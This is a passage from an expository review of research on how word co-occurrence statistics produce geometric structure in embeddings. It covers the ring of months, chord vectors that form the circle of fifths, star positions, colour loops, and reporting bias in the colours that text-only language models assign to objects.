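### Removing the evidence

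Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on sentences that mention two months, the most obvious source for learning their order. They set the entry for every pair of months to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance. They describe this as deleting the sentences, but that would also have changed the counts for other words. They then made vectors with 1,000 numbers each. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors came close to the original entries.

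Their explanation is that many words share a hidden variable, the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each word i has a season t_i when it is most common, so that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is largest at 0. Averaged over the year, the probability of finding two words together is

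P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

so it depends only on how far apart their seasons are. The ring then appears in the counts for every seasonal word. The months account for just 144 of the table's 625 million entries, and vectors with 1,000 numbers have too little room to record 144 exceptions to a pattern that hundreds of other words support.

In a smaller test that supports this, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle of months without any counts for pairs of months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also found that months co-occur in a cycle in Wikipedia text. It found that in a small network trained on that text, "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they occur near.

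### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theorem beyond rings and grids in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026). A symmetry here is a way of replacing words with one another that leaves the table unchanged, such as replacing each month with the next. They prove that any set of symmetries determines the kind of shape the vectors can form, while the text determines which parts of that shape are most prominent.

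One test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving all the chords up by the same interval, or turning them upside down so that major becomes minor, should leave the table roughly the same. A table with exactly this symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in the real one. The chord vectors formed the circle of fifths, an arrangement from music theory, almost exactly as predicted.

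Earlier researchers found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. If the models learned this from text, objects that are close in the sky should be mentioned together more often. Storan and colleagues found no sign of this in 17 million words of Wikipedia (correlation 0.01), but they did find it in four observing guides totalling only 131,000 words, presumably because such guides lead the reader across the sky from one object to the next.

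The researchers picked the four guides from 24 astronomy books because they showed this correlation, so the selection partly guarantees the result. But only about one of the 24 would be expected to pass their test by chance, and four did. Agreement between the guides' vectors and the true positions averaged 0.55, where 1 is perfect, against 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the objects. The language model Mistral Large 2 reached 0.92. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind closed that gap. A large model has probably also read star catalogues, which list positions as numbers, and these raise the same doubt as the tables of colour codes on web pages.

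### Measuring distance along the loop

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, gave an OpenAI text embedder colour names in the sentence "The color of the object is" and a question about it. The embeddings lay on a loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red.

The loop bends through several dimensions, so a straight line between two points may cut across it. Modell and colleagues prove that, if cosine similarity falls smoothly with distance for nearby colours, distances along the loop are proportional to distances between the colours themselves. For dates of the year, they found a correlation of 0.97 between the two kinds of distance. In the small model GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order, but recent years were spaced further apart. Using a logarithmic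 scale, counted back from the model's release in 2019, raised the correlation to 0.99.

They call equal spacing only "weakly plausible" for colours. They also made the task easier by removing pale and greyish colours, names taken from fruits and gemstones, and some outliers, and by keeping only the largest few directions. The order of the hues is therefore better established than the distances between them. The study didn't examine how often colour words occur together, so it can't show where the loop came from.

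### Do colour words have the symmetry?

Nobody appears to have tested whether colour words in ordinary text co-occur according to their distance on the colour circle. Karkada and colleagues list the colour wheel as an example of a ring and suggest that their theory may extend to it, but they tested only times and places. Huh and colleagues measured how often colours occur together in photographs rather than text. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart and compared the results with language models' distances between 20 colour words. Abdou and colleagues used simple word counts that matched human colour space weakly, which doesn't show that the counts follow a ring.

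There are reasons to expect an imperfect one. Traffic lights and Christmas may pair red with green, its opposite on the circle. If we change the red–green entry in the invented table from −1 to 0, we can work out the new distances from

|w_i − w_j|² = M_ii + M_jj − 2M_ij

The distance between red and green drops from 2 to 1.41, which is also the distance between red and yellow. One common pairing is enough to distort the square, unless many other words offset its effect.

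A ring also requires that no hue be special. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) examined 11 basic colour words in 135 languages inside a translation model. The direction along which the words varied most followed the order in which languages tend to acquire colour words (black and white first, then red). Only the next direction separated warm hues from cool ones. This is partly unsurprising, because black, white, grey and brown aren't on the hue circle, but it shows that hue is not the main thing that distinguishes colour words in such a model.

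The idea of a hidden variable may still apply to colour. Embers, blood, leaves and ice all have typical colours, and each occurs near many other words. Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, looked for indirect links between words. In their example, someone who reads about cooking with green tomatoes, and elsewhere about cooking with unripe tomatoes, could connect "green" with "unripe" without ever seeing the two words together.

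Twenty sighted people and 12 people born blind rated nine colour words on 17 scales such as cold to hot. Word vectors trained on fiction predicted both groups' ratings. A difference of one standard deviation in the vectors went with a difference of 0.68 in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. Some colour associations are well known. For example, 18% of people asked for a word that goes with "unripe" say "green". Allowing for these associations lowered the figures only to 0.58 and 0.37, so the predictions don't depend on just a few familiar pairs. Vectors trained on fiction also predicted the ratings better than vectors trained on about ten times as much web text, perhaps because novels often describe people turning red with anger. These results concern what colours suggest to people, not which hues look alike.

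Shapes lack even an agreed arrangement to start from. Months have an order and stars have coordinates, but there is no standard ring or line on which to place a banana, a bottle and a chair. Storan and colleagues say that many families of words will lack any such symmetry.

### Green bananas

The theory also assumes that the counts reflect the world, but writers tend to leave out what everyone knows. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) measured this tendency, called reporting bias, for the colours of 521 common objects. They compared people's ratings of how often each object has each of 11 colours with how often writers put each colour word directly before the object's name. In Google's collection of digitised books, for example, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana".

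Writers named the colour in 5.6% of mentions of objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. For objects with one typical colour, the most common colour in the books was right only 43.9% of the time. In an older study, *Colourful Language* (2013), the figure was 31% to 38% for 177 broader categories of words. Paik and colleagues found that GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the text-only models of the time, did no better than the books, and that their answers matched the text more closely than they matched people's judgements. Training on images reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

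Results from larger models overturned the conclusion that learning from text alone has this limit. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested the text-only models GPT-3 and PaLM on the same objects. The table shows PaLM's results for objects with one typical colour, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Source of the answer | Typical colour correct | Correlation with people | Correlation with counts in books |
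|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in books | 43.9% | 0.44 | 1 |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 53.0% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 73.2% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 80.8% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The largest GPT-3 reached 82.3%. The researchers considered only one of ten errors by the largest PaLM, a red picnic basket, to be a clear mistake.

The books were not the models' training text, and the counts covered only colour words directly before a noun. A large model could have learned from longer passages, or learned that "most bananas are" is usually followed by the usual colour, while "a green banana" mentions an unusual one. It could also have inferred the colour from other words that go with bananas, in the way the vectors captured the order of the months. Liu and colleagues didn't distinguish between these possibilities.

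Two studies from 2026 suggest that colour is no longer where reporting bias does most harm. For its test, *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) collected nouns for which language models kept choosing an object's main colour even when the question put another colour first. Small models erred in the other direction, towards the colours that writers bother to mention. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), which studied vision-language models, leaves colour out because it is an easy case. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can combine what it has learned about each word. "Before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes that look nothing alike, and larger models didn't make up for what captions leave out about such scenes.

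### Only the broad outline?

The theory predicts that word statistics capture broad structure most strongly. Slow waves, which separate summer from winter or warm from cool, are the largest. Telling neighbouring items apart depends on faster waves, which are smaller and more easily lost in noisy counts. This fits the finding that language and vision models agree more about broad neighbourhoods than about close neighbours, although no one has shown that word statistics are the reason.

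For the stars, Storan and colleagues compared the vectors directly with the simplest pattern on the sphere, which gives an object's rough position, and with the next, more detailed one. For the observing guides, agreement fell from 0.55 with the simplest pattern to 0.39 with the more detailed one, while shuffled objects scored 0.22 and 0.27. For Mistral Large 2, it fell from 0.92 to 0.73. Because the detail was still clearly present in the larger model, a shortage of relevant text seems a better explanation for the drop than a fixed limit on what text can carry.

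Colour may be a less favourable case, because models' arrangement of colours weakens towards the output. Loyola and colleagues also measured how many directions each layer's embeddings spread over, and found that layers concentrated in a few directions matched human colour space less well. The correlations between spread and match were mostly between 0.76 and 0.99, but both change with depth, so one need not cause the other. If concentration in fewer directions does blur fine distinctions between colours, more text about colour might not be enough by itself to restore them.
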